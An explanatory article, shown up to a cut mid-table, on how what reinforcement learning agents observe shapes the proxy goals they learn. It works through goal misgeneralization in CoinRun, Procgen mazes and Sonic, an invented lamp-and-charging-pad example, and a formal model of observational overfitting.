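# How what reinforcement learning agents observe shapes the proxy goals they learn

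## What an agent observes and which goals it can learn

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by letting it act in an environment and scoring the results. After each batch of attempts, a learning algorithm adjusts the agent so that its score tends to rise. Engineers use this method to train game-playing programs, robots and language models that write software. Sometimes the agent learns something other than what they intended. For example, an agent that was supposed to fetch a coin may learn to run to the right instead, because the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training.

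An agent's proxy goal is not programmed in, but results from the reward, the situations the agent meets in training, the learning algorithm and the agent's input. Designers choose some aspects of the input, such as where a camera points, whether the picture includes the score, and whether a robot receives its joint angles as numbers. Some of the effect of these choices on the learned goal can be worked out by logic, because an agent cannot act on information it does not have, but the rest has to be found by experiment.

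### States, observations and policies

At any moment the environment is in some *state*, a description of everything that affects what happens next. In a maze game, this is the position of every wall, object and creature. The agent receives an *observation*, chooses an *action*, and gets a *reward*, a number that the designers have tied to the outcomes they want. Then the state changes and the cycle repeats. A *policy* is the rule that turns what the agent has received into an action, and training changes the policy.

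An observation may contain the whole state but usually contains less. The *observation function* φ turns a state s into the agent's input φ(s), and *observation design* means choosing what that input contains and how it is framed and encoded. In the standard formal model, which *Unraveling the Complexity of Memory in RL Agents* (2024) lays out, the reward depends on the state and the action, but the agent never receives the state itself. A designer can therefore reward an agent for reaching something it cannot see. An agent can make up for some of the missing information by remembering past observations. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) distinguishes stationary policies, which depend only on the current observation, from history-dependent ones, which depend on all observations so far and their order.

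Two training practices recur in experiments on this subject. *Behavioural cloning* uses no reward. It trains the policy on recordings of an expert to predict the expert's action from the observation. The policy may rely on anything that accompanies the action. For example, a cloned driver can learn to brake when it sees that its own brake light is on. *Procedural generation* produces training levels by algorithm, so that the agent meets thousands of different mazes or game maps and cannot succeed by memorising a sequence of moves.

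### Proxy goals and lost competence

The *intended goal* is what the designers want the agent to pursue. A *proxy goal* is a different goal that earns high reward in training because it coincides with the intended goal there. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) defines *goal misgeneralization* as a failure that occurs when conditions differ from training. The agent collects little of the reward it was trained on but still acts competently, in a way that looks directed at some other reward. If it instead gets stuck or acts aimlessly, that is a *capability failure*.

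In this definition, behaviour "looks directed" when the agent's path is more probable if the agent was pursuing a reward, averaged over many possible rewards, than if it was following an arbitrary policy with no goal. Langosco and colleagues made this comparison in a small grid world, scoring each explanation by its negative log-probability, so a lower score means a better fit. A policy that walked to the goal's former location scored 14.1 as a goal-seeker and 30 as an arbitrary policy. A policy that got stuck when its starting point moved scored 72 and 69, implying about a 7 percent chance that it was pursuing any goal. The calculation is intractable for large environments, so researchers instead watch what the agent does and propose a goal that would explain it.

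The other half of the definition is looser. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) calls the definition semi-formal because it never specifies what counts as low reward. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) drops the restriction to reinforcement learning and requires that the agent still be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new conditions. Its main example is an agent that has to visit coloured spheres in an order it does not know, alongside an expert bot that does. When the experimenters turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a capability failure. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that bot and accumulated penalties, because it had learned to follow its partner. The agent's observations included the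 rewards it had just received, so it had evidence that something was wrong, but its behaviour did not change.

Langosco and colleagues name two preconditions for goal misgeneralization. Training must be varied enough for the agent to learn skills that still work when conditions change, and there must be a proxy that correlates with the intended goal in training but diverges from it later. Neither condition guarantees that the agent will learn the proxy. The researchers expect it to do so when the proxy is easier to learn, either because it depends on simpler features or provides reward more often.

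A proxy goal usually depends on a *cue*, a feature of the observation that an agent can base its actions on. A *spurious cue* predicts the right action or the reward in training but not after conditions change. A *shortcut* is a rule that is based on a spurious cue and is easier to learn than the intended rule. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field has no agreed formal definition of a shortcut feature, and proposes one that compares two features in the cases where they conflict. Those are the only cases in which an observer can tell a proxy goal from the intended one by watching the agent.

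### What a policy can depend on

A policy without memory is a function π of the observation. If two states s and s′ produce the same observation, so that φ(s) = φ(s′), then π(φ(s)) = π(φ(s′)), and the agent treats the two states alike whatever its goal. Similarly, an agent with memory must make the same decision after any two histories that look the same to it. *What should be observed for optimal reward in POMDPs?* (Konsta, Lluch Lafuente and Matheja, 2024) includes this condition in its definition of an admissible strategy.

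Let c(s) be the value of some cue in state s. A policy can follow the cue only if some function g computes it from the input: c(s) = g(φ(s)), or, with memory, c(sₜ) = g(o₀, a₀, …, oₜ), where the o's are observations and the a's are actions. A *recoverable cue* is one that designers have removed from the input but that the agent can still compute in this way. An imperfect g that is right more often than chance still lets a policy follow the cue more often than chance.

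To pursue a proxy goal competently, an agent must act differently in states where the goal calls for different actions. Deleting a cue from the agent's observations therefore rules out a proxy goal only if no other feature can guide those actions and the agent cannot reconstruct the cue.

The same condition applies to the intended goal, and deleting part of the observation can remove information that goal requires. In an example from Konsta and colleagues, an agent starts at one of four positions on a line, two on either side of a goal, and each move it attempts succeeds half the time. The agent observes its distance from the goal but not which side it is on. Any fixed choice of direction for each distance fails, because the agent must step right from the position just left of the goal and left from the position just right of it. An agent that chooses a direction at random each time takes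 ten steps on average. With memory, it takes about 4.7, because a change in distance after a move reveals which side it is on.

Other information can be deleted from an agent's observations without hurting its performance. Konsta and colleagues also place an agent at random in one of the eight free cells of a three-by-three grid whose goal is in a corner. An agent that can tell all the cells apart needs 2.25 steps on average. An agent with just two sensors, in the two cells above the goal, also averages 2.25 steps by going right where there is no sensor and down where there is one. With the two sensors in other cells, the average can rise to 2.75. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the general result that merging all states that share the same best action preserves the best policy. But this merging requires knowing the best action in every state, which means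 having already solved the task. Konsta and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can decide, for every task, whether a given number of distinguishable observations is enough to reach a given level of performance.

Hiding information from an agent cannot improve the best policy available to it, because any policy that works on the reduced observation would also work on the full one. Removing information can therefore help only by changing which policy the learning algorithm finds.

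### An invented example: the lamp and the charging pad

In this invented example, a robot must reach a charging pad in one of a room's four corners, and it has time to visit only one corner. Every room also has a lamp. In 95 of 100 training rooms, the lamp is beside the pad, and in the other five it is in a different corner. In the test rooms, the lamp is in a random corner, so it is beside the pad in only 25 of 100. The robot always reaches the corner it chooses, so its success depends only on that choice.

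A robot that goes to the lamp succeeds in 95 training rooms and 25 test rooms. In the other 75 test rooms it drives smoothly to the wrong corner, which is goal misgeneralization. If the pad is easy to see, a robot that goes to the pad succeeds in every room. Its advantage in training is only five rooms in a hundred, which may be too small to rule out the lamp-follower. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) calls a level *distinguishing* if the best behaviour for the proxy can fall short of the intended goal there. The paper proves that a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere can count as a solution if the share of distinguishing levels in training is no larger than the margin by which training may miss the optimum. In this example, the lamp-follower would be an acceptable result of any training that allows scores within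 five points of the best.

Suppose next that the pad is a grey plate on a grey floor. The robot recognises it in 80 rooms of 100 and guesses a corner in the other 20, getting five of those right. It scores 85 in training, ten points less than the lamp-follower, so training rewards following the lamp more. A robot that goes to the pad where it recognises it and to the lamp elsewhere scores higher in training than a robot that uses only one of these cues.

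| What the robot does | Successes per 100 training rooms | Successes per 100 test rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Goes to the lamp | 95 | 25 |
| Goes to a pad that is easy to see | 100 | 100 |
| Goes to a pad that is hard to see, guesses when it fails to recognise it | 85 | 85 |
| Goes to the hard-to-see pad if it recognises it, otherwise to the lamp | 99 | 85 |
| Lamp hidden: goes to the lamp's glow | 95 | 25 |
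| Lamp hidden and pad invisible: guesses | 25 | 25 |

The designers now hide the lamp by *masking*, which means blanking out chosen parts of the input. If nothing else in the input reveals the lamp's position, no policy can follow it, and the robot can score at most 85 in both kinds of room by using the grey pad. That is 14 points lower in training than the two-cue robot, but training can no longer produce the robot that scores 25 in the test rooms. The trade-off looks worthwhile, but it depends on the robot being able to see the pad. If the pad were flush with the floor and invisible, the lamp would be the only evidence of the pad's location, and masking the lamp would leave the robot guessing in every room.

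Finally, the mask could cover the lamp but not the light it throws on the wall. The bright patch marks the lamp's corner as reliably as the lamp did, so a robot that heads for the patch scores 95 and 25, as before. If the glow were so faint that the robot could see it in only 60 rooms of 100 and guessed in the rest, it would score 67 in training, well below the 85 of the robot that looks for the pad. The robot could still partly recover the cue, but it would no longer be the best one to follow on its own.

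### How hidden information returns

Real observations often contain indirect evidence of things an agent can't observe directly. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) calls the variables an agent receives directly observable, and the rest latent for that agent. In one example, a weather-reporting agent receives temperature, rainfall and wind speed but no reading of sunshine. Because sunshine influences these measurements, the agent can still make a fair guess at whether the sun was out.

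An agent with enough memory can infer what a missing sensor would have measured, so removing the sensor may not remove the information. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained agents without vision to reach a given point inside virtual copies of real houses. The agents sensed only their own movement, yet they reached the target 95.1 percent of the time in houses they had never been in, mostly by following walls. They had no collision sensor, but an unusual displacement after a command to move forward is good evidence of a collision. A simple classifier reading the agents' memory could tell whether the last action had ended in a collision with 98 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Agents limited to a single step of memory almost never reached the target, and performance improved as memory grew to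 about a thousand steps.

An agent's own habits can also create a cue. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) uses a T-shaped maze in which a green or purple signal, visible only at the start, shows which of two goals holds the reward. In principle, the agent needs to know both the signal and its own location when it reaches the end of the corridor. But once it habitually takes one lane after green and the other after purple, its location is enough, and it can forget the signal. When ice was added to the corridor, making agents slip from one lane to the other, those trained with PPO, a common algorithm that learns only from its current policy's experience, could no longer pick the correct goal. *Breaking Habits* (2025) describes such shortcuts as effective only along the routes the agent normally takes.

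Removing observations cannot fix this case, because the shortcut uses a subset of what the intended task uses. Without its location, the agent cannot do the task at all. Inspecting the maze before training would not have revealed the spurious cue either, because the cue did not exist until the agent had formed its habit. Wider experience did help. DQN, an algorithm that learns from a store of older experience, kept performing well in the icy maze as long as the store was large, and PPO also performed well when random actions replaced a fifth of its choices. These are very small grid worlds, and Suau and colleagues leave open how often the effect arises in realistic environments.

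### Deleting, re-encoding and varying the training data

A designer who suspects that an agent will rely on the wrong cue has three options. *Deleting* the cue from the input shrinks the set of policies the agent could learn, provided the agent can't recover the cue from what it still observes. *Re-encoding* keeps the information but changes its form, for example by recolouring an object, enlarging it, or supplying coordinates instead of pixels. *Varying the training data* leaves the cue in the input but changes the levels so that the cue stops predicting reward.

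Re-encoding an observation without losing information rules out no policies, because any policy that worked on the old input has an exact counterpart on the new one. Re-encoding can therefore only have an effect through the learning algorithm, and there is good evidence that this effect can be large. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguished a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the right answer) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it). In one test, they gave an image classifier pictures containing a circle and a square whose colours both indicated the class. When they made the circle much larger than the square, the classifier relied on the circle's colour even where it was the less reliable of the two. In the lamp example, recolouring the grey pad in the camera image so that the robot always recognises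 it raises the pad-follower from 85 to 100, above the lamp-follower's 95, without hiding anything.

Hermann and colleagues studied classifiers, but Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found something similar in agents. They trained more than a hundred agents to reach an object of a given colour and shape in a maze, then offered them pairs of objects in 276 new combinations. Shape generally influenced the agents' choices more than colour, although both had predicted the reward equally well. Agents trained first on one object and then on another kept a preference for the first object's features. Which features are available also depends on the network. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) compared Transformers, the design behind most language models, with plain layered networks on artificial data. The Transformers coped better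 with noisy features but had more trouble learning complex ones, even when these were highly predictive. The networks also differed in size and training settings, so architecture may not explain the whole difference. Still, a designer cannot assume that an encoding that helps one network learn the intended goal will also help another.

Varying the training data changes how much reward the proxy goal earns. If the lamp stands beside the pad in p of 100 training rooms, a robot that follows the lamp scores p, while one that seeks the hard-to-see pad scores 85 wherever the lamp is. The pad-seeker therefore scores higher once the lamp is moved away from the pad in more than 15 of the 100 rooms. Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured comparable thresholds in mazes where a mouse has to find cheese. When the cheese usually lay on a dish, the agent learned to go for the cheese once the two were apart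 in about 1 percent of training levels. When the cheese usually lay in the top left corner, it had to be elsewhere in around 10 percent of levels.

They also tried to use fewer such levels by letting an adversary choose the levels on which the agent fell furthest short of the best possible score. An agent that ignores the cheese does badly when the cheese is away from the corner, so the adversary chooses more of those levels. In theory, this rules out goal misgeneralization if the adversary is ideal and training is near-perfect. In the corner maze, it reduced the share of distinguishing levels needed to 1 percent or less. The practical versions still failed when distinguishing levels were too rare for the adversary to find. The designers do not need to know the proxy in advance, but they must be able to produce levels in which it fails, and the reward must be correct in those levels too.

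## The CoinRun agent that goes right instead of fetching the coin

The agent that runs right instead of fetching the coin comes from experiments with CoinRun, a simple video game that OpenAI researchers built to test how well agents handle levels they haven't seen before. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov et al., 2018) describes the rules. The agent controls a character that starts at the far left of a level and has to get past chasms, saws and patrolling monsters to reach a single coin, which is the only source of reward. A level ends when the character gets the coin, dies or reaches 1,000 time steps. An algorithm generates the levels, so the obstacles vary, but the coin is always at the far right.

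### What the agent sees

At each step the agent receives a 64 by 64 pixel colour image centred on its character. This *agent-centred view* moves with the character, so it does not directly show how far along the level the character is. The coin and the wall behind it come into view only near the end of the level. The character approaches the coin from the left, which limits where the coin can appear in the image. *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) analysed a network trained on CoinRun and noted that coins never appeared in the left half of its images.

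A still image does not show speed, which the agent needs to know to time its jumps. Cobbe and colleagues considered three ways of supplying it: showing several successive frames, giving the network a memory, or painting two small squares in the top left corner of the image. The shade of one square encodes horizontal speed, from black for full speed left to white for full speed right, and the other square does the same for vertical speed. Agents could learn the game with any of these methods, but they learned fastest with the painted squares.

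CoinRun later became one of the 16 games in Procgen, a test suite released with *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019). The Procgen version keeps the image size but omits the speed squares, which makes the game significantly harder. Langosco and colleagues used this version in their goal misgeneralization experiments. Their agents received one frame at a time and had no memory, so they could judge the character's speed only from indirect signs such as its pose.

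### Moving the coin

Langosco and colleagues trained agents with PPO on 100,000 levels, each with the coin next to the wall at the right-hand end. They then tested them on levels with the coin at a random reachable spot. The agents still dodged the obstacles and reached the end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin.

An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it by accident, so the researchers worked out how often a policy would miss a coin it could not see. Even the agents that had only ever found the coin at the end missed it less often than that, so the coin may have had some effect on their behaviour.

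The researchers also trained a series of agents, each with the coin placed at random in a different share of its training levels. When that share was just 2 percent, the agents missed far fewer coins, and larger shares helped further. These agents received the same kind of image as before, and the only change was in how well going right predicted the reward.

### Going right or going to the wall

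An agent that runs past the coin to the end of the level could have the proxy goal of reaching the end wall, which was beside the coin in every training level, or of moving right. Langosco and colleagues separated these possibilities and found that two parts of the same agent had learned different proxies.

PPO trains both the policy and a *value estimate*, which predicts how much reward is still to come. The algorithm uses this estimate to determine whether an action turned out better than expected. After training, the policy acts without it. In these agents, the policy and the value estimate both used the output of the same image-processing layers.

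The researchers averaged the value estimate over 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin, to find out what affected it. The estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, but the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. In maps of the pixels the estimate was most sensitive to, the end wall stood out at least as much as the coin, although the coin could still have played a smaller role.

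To test the policy, the researchers made levels in which the character could walk through the end wall. An agent trying to reach the wall should stop there, or come back after passing through. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right. In a typical episode, it did this even though the value estimate had peaked just before the character touched the wall, about where the coin would have been in training.

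The policy had therefore learned to move right, while the value estimate had learned to assign high value to the wall. Both had the same observations and reward, so the observations did not by themselves determine which proxy each learned. A designer who inspected only the value estimate would conclude that the wall was the spurious cue and might hide it, but the policy's behaviour did not depend on stopping at the wall.

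### Whether the network registers the coin

Hilton and colleagues found evidence that the agent's behaviour is not caused by a failure to learn to recognise coins. They studied a network they had trained on the original CoinRun, with the speed squares. The network failed only about one level in 200. By tracing which internal features raised or lowered its value estimate, they found one that responded strongly to coins. In one frame, the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, for a coin, and its estimated chance of success rose from 95 to 98 percent. The coin feature also responded to the horizontal speed square when it was white, which meant that the character was moving right at full speed.

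But when the coin was moved elsewhere in the level, the same network ignored it and went to the end. Those levels also lacked the speed squares, so the coin's position wasn't the only change in the network's input. Still, the case shows that an agent can have a working coin detector without the goal of fetching coins.

Hilton and colleagues offer a small calculation that helps to explain this. Coins and long walls appear together at the end of every training level. Suppose that the value estimate ought to rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view, and let *a* be the coin's contribution and *b* the wall's. Training then fixes only the sum:

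a + b = 2

The network could learn a = 1 and b = 1, a = 3 and b = −1, or a = 0 and b = 2, and its estimates would be the same. The last solution is close to what Langosco and colleagues measured in their agents. These solutions give different estimates only when a coin appears without a wall or a wall without a coin, and neither happens in training.

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested whether a later part of the network responded to the coin. They let a CoinRun agent hand over control to a second agent that had trained with randomly placed coins. When the first agent's uncertainty about its next action triggered the handover, most handovers came at the far right wall, after the agent had already missed the coin. It rarely handed over control when it reached the coin in the middle of the level, although the coin's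 position was what differed from training.

They then trained two controllers to decide when to hand over control. One received the game image and handed over control in 11.4 percent of steps with the coin present and never when the coin was absent. The other received only the output of the first agent's second-to-last layer. It handed over control in 6.1 percent of steps with the coin present and 13.4 percent with the coin absent, and seemed to respond to ledges instead. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all.

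That conclusion is stronger than the test supports, because a controller might not use information in its input if ledges are an easier guide. It also doesn't conflict with the finding of Hilton and colleagues, who identified a coin feature in the third of five image-processing layers of a different network. A network can detect a coin in an early layer and discard the information before it chooses an action. In either case, the coin was visible in the image, and the controller that received the image learned to use it. The agent could have learned to pursue the coin because its observations included it, but training did not require this.

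### Replications and a remedy

The result does not depend on PPO or on the lack of memory. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm, V-MPO, and a network with memory. They trained ten agents from different random starting points and tested each on 1,000 episodes. When the coin was always at the end of the level in training, the agents again learned to go to the end. They collected almost the same reward when the coin was invisible, which suggests that they collected nearly all their coins by accident.

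Shah and colleagues then varied the coin's position in training, but only within the rightmost 20 percent of the level. This was enough for the agents to fetch coins anywhere in the level at test time.

The agent-centred view may help to explain why such a narrow range was enough. If the end wall is out of view, a coin four-fifths of the way along a level looks much like a coin a third of the way along, because the image does not show the character's overall position. An agent that has learned to head for one will probably head for the other. The start of the level requires no new behaviour either, because the coin is usually out of sight and a coin-seeking agent should also go right until one appears. The two goals lead to different actions only in the few frames when a coin is visible and continuing right would miss it. I inferred this explanation from how the game works, and Shah and colleagues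 did not test other views.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, measured more directly how little the standard agent's coin-collecting depends on pursuing the coin. They trained an agent as Langosco and colleagues did and tested it on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It got the coin in 59.13 percent of them, compared with 55.50 percent for a simple program that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down-right. The researchers attribute the 3.63-percentage-point difference to the trained agent's skill at avoiding hazards. In one level, the trained agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin visible behind it.

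Their remedy, a proprietary method called ACE, gives the agent unlabelled images from the new levels but no reward there. The agent first collects images from 50 of these levels, moving mostly right. ACE then compares them with rewarded and unrewarded images from training and produces two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A "prudent" version of the agent maximises the average of the two. In the full version, a person looks at a picture illustrating each candidate and chooses the correct one, and the agent then trains on that reward for another 100,000 steps.

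| Agent | Information beyond the training levels | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Random rightward moves | None, and no images at all | 55.50% |
| Standard trained agent | None | 59.13% |
| Prudent ACE agent | Unlabelled images of new levels | 65.42% |
| Full ACE agent | Unlabelled images and one human choice | 71.70% |

The full ACE agent went back for the coin in the level where the standard agent got stuck at the wall. It still failed to get the coin in more than a quarter of the levels. Because the algorithm is proprietary, other researchers cannot easily tell which part of it produced the gain. Armstrong and colleagues note that their scores differ considerably from those of Langosco and colleagues because the two groups used different baselines.

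Their figures nevertheless allow a rough estimate of how weakly training favours the proxy. If a right-moving agent gets 59 percent of randomly placed coins by accident, it misses 41 percent. With the coin placed at random in 2 percent of training levels, it would miss about 0.8 more rewards per hundred levels than an agent that always fetches the coin. In the experiments of Langosco and colleagues, a penalty of around this size was enough to visibly change most of the agents' behaviour. Moving the coin in a few levels is therefore an easy correction, provided the designers know that the coin's position is the problem.

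### The corner of the maze and the keys in the inventory

Langosco and colleagues found a similar proxy in a maze game, in which a mouse has to reach a piece of cheese. During training the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they put it elsewhere, the agent ignored it and went to the upper right corner. (In another maze experiment, two visible features of the target came into conflict instead of a feature and a location.)

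A little variation in training helped less here than in CoinRun. The researchers placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner and enlarged that region step by step. As the region grew, the agent did better on mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, but it kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

The view could be part of the reason. The standard Procgen maze game shows the whole maze, so the agent can always see where the cheese is relative to the upper right corner. It can therefore learn a rule such as "go to the upper right, then look for cheese nearby", which works for every training level when the cheese stays within a small region. In CoinRun's agent-centred view, most images contain no such landmark. However, the games differ in many other ways, and Langosco and colleagues did not train maze agents with each kind of view to compare them.

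In a third game, keys and chests, the agent walks through a maze, picks up keys and uses each key to open one chest. Only opening a chest earns a reward. The training levels contained twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good policy. The test levels contained twice as many keys as chests. The agent still collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although it had no use for half of them and the detour delayed its reward.

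Langosco and colleagues suggest that collecting keys was easier to learn because it provides more frequent feedback than opening chests. But some of the agent's behaviour suggests that the design of the image played a role. The top right corner of the screen shows the keys that the agent is carrying. Occasionally the agent tried to reach these pictures as if they were keys in the maze, and spent the rest of the episode doing so while chests remained unopened.

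Deleting this display would be a poor solution because the agent has no memory and could not otherwise tell whether it was carrying a key and should head for a chest. A safer change might be to show the same information differently, for example as a number or a coloured bar. The image would still show how many keys the agent held, but it would no longer contain a key-like object that the agent could never reach. This could plausibly stop the agent from chasing its own inventory, but probably not from collecting more real keys than it needs, because that habit comes from the scarcity of keys in training. Langosco and colleagues did not try this change, and they do not report how often the agent chased its inventory.

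### A goal that needs no visual cue

An agent needs little information to go right in CoinRun. When Cobbe and colleagues created Procgen, they trained a policy on each game with its observations masked out, to find out what score was trivially achievable. In CoinRun, this blind policy scored 5 out of 10, so it got the coin in about half of the levels. By comparison, Keshari (2026) found in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* that an agent choosing its actions at random scored 3.28 on the easier setting of the game. A blind policy without memory has the same input at every step, so it can only learn a fixed set of probabilities for the actions. In CoinRun, those probabilities presumably favour moving and jumping to the right.

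Some randomness probably helps such a policy, because a character that repeats one move can get stuck behind an obstacle. Keshari found a related effect in sighted CoinRun agents after brief training. They scored 5.72 when they sampled each action from the policy's probabilities, but 3.57 when they always took the most probable action, which was not measurably better than random play. Keshari suggests that a fixed choice may repeat a failing move where random variation would eventually succeed, but the experiment did not isolate the cause.

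A policy can follow a cue only if it can compute that cue from its input. The instruction "go right" is the same in every state, so a constant function can produce it whatever the observation contains. Cropping or masking the image therefore cannot make this proxy impossible to learn, even if the whole image is black.

The agent does need to see the obstacles. When Hilton and colleagues made the saws invisible to their trained network, the share of levels it lost to saws rose from 0.37 to 32.20 percent. It still completed about two-thirds of the levels, and its failures from other causes barely changed. When the researchers instead left the saws in the image and disabled the network's saw-detecting feature, it lost only 12.76 percent of levels to saws, so it must have had other ways of detecting them. Hiding the saws made the agent much worse at avoiding them than disabling the feature did,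 but in both cases it kept heading for the end of the level.

Hiding the end wall would probably have a similarly limited effect on the policy. It would remove the feature the value estimate relied on most, so the estimate might rely more on the coin, the other visible sign that the reward was near. That could influence the policy during training, since PPO uses the value estimate to evaluate actions. But a policy that goes right would still collect the coin in every training level it survived, so a better value estimate would not push it to change direction.

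The order in which the agent learns probably matters too. Early in training, moving right is an easy way to earn more reward, and the blind policy shows that it works about half the time. After that, most of the remaining failures come from obstacles, so further training mainly rewards the agent for avoiding them. Recognising the coin adds almost nothing, because an agent that reaches the end gets it anyway. Brown and Young found a similar effect in their maze agents. When the target in a second stage of training shared a feature with the first target, the agents came to value its new feature much less than they otherwise would have. Their agents learned about colours and shapes instead of directions, so this is only an analogy, but it suggests that an early habit of going right could keep the agent from valuing the coin later.

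A 2022 forum post, *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, offers a different explanation, based on simplicity. "Go to the end of the level" should take fewer of the network's parameters to specify than "pick up the coin and go to the end of the level". More combinations of parameter values would then produce the simpler goal, so training would be more likely to find one of them. A commenter replied that the order in which an agent learns things may matter more than how simple they are. The post proposes experiments but does not report any, and the CoinRun results are compatible with both explanations.

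No published experiment appears to have changed what a CoinRun agent sees during training and then measured which goal it learned. Cobbe and colleagues compared several ways of conveying speed to the agent. They also covered random rectangles of the image with random colours, which improved scores on new levels. But the coin was at the right-hand end of every level, so an agent that fetches coins and an agent that goes right would earn the same reward. The invisible-coin tests changed the image only after training.

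A direct experiment would train separate groups of agents with the end wall hidden, the coin enlarged or the view widened, and then test all of them with the coin moved. Enlarging the coin seems the most promising change, since Trinh and colleagues point out that it takes up very few pixels. On its own, this might have little effect, because going right would earn just as much reward as before. It could help most if a few training levels also put the coin somewhere else, because agents that could see the coin more easily might learn to fetch it from even fewer such levels than the 2 percent that Langosco and colleagues used.

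## Scoreboards, backgrounds and the number of training levels

An agent can go right in CoinRun without looking at anything, but in other games the spurious cue appears on the screen. An early example comes from *Sonic the Hedgehog*, a side-scrolling game. In the version researchers use for experiments, the agent earns reward for moving Sonic further along the level. In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) trained agents on 47 levels until the agents reached a reward of about 5,000, then tested them on 11 unseen levels.

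The researchers made saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. The maps highlighted the timer and scoreboard in the top left corner, along with clouds and textures in the background. These all track progress through a level. The game is deterministic, so the same actions from the same start always have the same result. An agent with a settled routine therefore reaches each obstacle at about the same time in every attempt, and it can use the timer to decide when to jump. The background slides backwards as Sonic moves forwards, so it also shows how far he has gone. In a new level the obstacles are in different places, so the old timings no longer work.

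Saliency maps alone are weak evidence. In *Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Bertoin and Rachelson (2022) found sharply focused maps even in agents that performed worse than the best one they trained. But Song and colleagues also changed what the agent saw. An agent shown only the scoreboard still trained to a reward of 5,000. It may have earned some of that reward without using any cue, since always running and jumping to the right also makes progress.

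They then trained agents with a black rectangle over the scoreboard. Average test reward rose from 1,052 to 1,141 with a small image network called NatureCNN, and from 1,130 to 1,250 with a deeper one called IMPALA. The gains were roughly 10 percent, and repeated runs varied by about 40 points. The scoreboard had therefore lowered reward on new levels somewhat, but agents trained without it still collected far less there than the 5,000 they had reached in training. They could still see the moving background, and could probably recover from it much of what the timer had shown.

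### One task shown through many pictures

Song and colleagues call this problem *observational overfitting*: an agent comes to depend on properties of the observation that are irrelevant to how the game works. In their formal model, every level has the same states, actions, rewards and rules. Only the observation function changes:

φ_θ(s) = h(f(s), g_θ(s))

Here θ identifies the level. The useful features f(s), such as the character and the monsters, have the same meaning in every level. The decorative features g_θ(s), such as scenery, also depend on the state, but differently in each level. The function h combines the two into one picture. Within a single level, the decorations alone may be enough to choose the right action.

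A simplified version of a case that Song and colleagues solved exactly shows how extra levels help. Suppose that the state is a number s and the right action is −s, which brings it back to zero. The agent sees s itself, which is the useful feature. It also sees a decorative copy of s, and each level displays this copy in a place that no other level uses. The agent gives the useful feature a weight w and the copy in level i a weight vᵢ, so its action is −(w + vᵢ)s. Perfect performance in level i requires only that

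w + vᵢ = 1

As with the coin and the wall in CoinRun, training fixes only the sum. How the agent splits it depends on gradient descent, the usual procedure for adjusting a network's weights. If all the weights start at zero, every level pushes w up, but only level i pushes vᵢ up. With m levels, w grows m times as fast as each vᵢ, and training ends at

w = m/(m + 1) and vᵢ = 1/(m + 1)

In a new level, the copy appears in a position for which the agent has learned no weight, so only w counts. An agent trained on one level makes half the necessary correction, an agent trained on ten makes 91 percent of it, and an agent trained on a hundred makes 99 percent.

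The outcome is different if the copy appears in the same place in every training level. Each level raises both weights equally, and both end at one half, however many levels there are. If the copy later disappears, the agent makes half the correction.

Real networks are more complicated than this, partly because they start from random weights. Song and colleagues proved that in their one-step case, random starting weights add an error that gradient descent cannot remove when there are few levels, because some of those weights have no effect in any training level. They also simulated a longer linear control task with 100 useful inputs and 1,000 decorative ones. The gap between training and test performance grew roughly with the square root of the number of decorative inputs.

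Another experiment hid the useful features and showed the agent only the decorations. Nothing the agent learned could carry over to a new level, so its success in training measured how much it could memorise. On a linear control task, NatureCNN, with about 600,000 weights, memorised 30 levels but not 50. IMPALA, with 622,000, memorised two but not five, and a larger IMPALA with 823,000 could not memorise even two. These networks rank in the opposite order on new CoinRun levels, where the larger IMPALA does best. The number of levels needed to prevent memorising therefore depends on the network as well as the game.

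The problem is hard to detect from training scores. Song and colleagues trained sixteen networks, most of them designed for classifying photographs, on 100 CoinRun levels. All scored 9 or 10 out of 10 in training, but their scores on new levels ranged from 2.5 to 6.5.

### How many levels it takes

In 2018, researchers still commonly trained and tested agents on the same levels. To measure how much overfitting this concealed, Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 CoinRun levels, and one on an unlimited supply, then tested them all on new levels. They did the same with random mazes in which the agent sees only a nine-by-nine patch around itself. The table gives the percentage of levels solved by agents with IMPALA networks.

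| Number of training levels | CoinRun: training levels | CoinRun: new levels | Mazes: training levels | Mazes: new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
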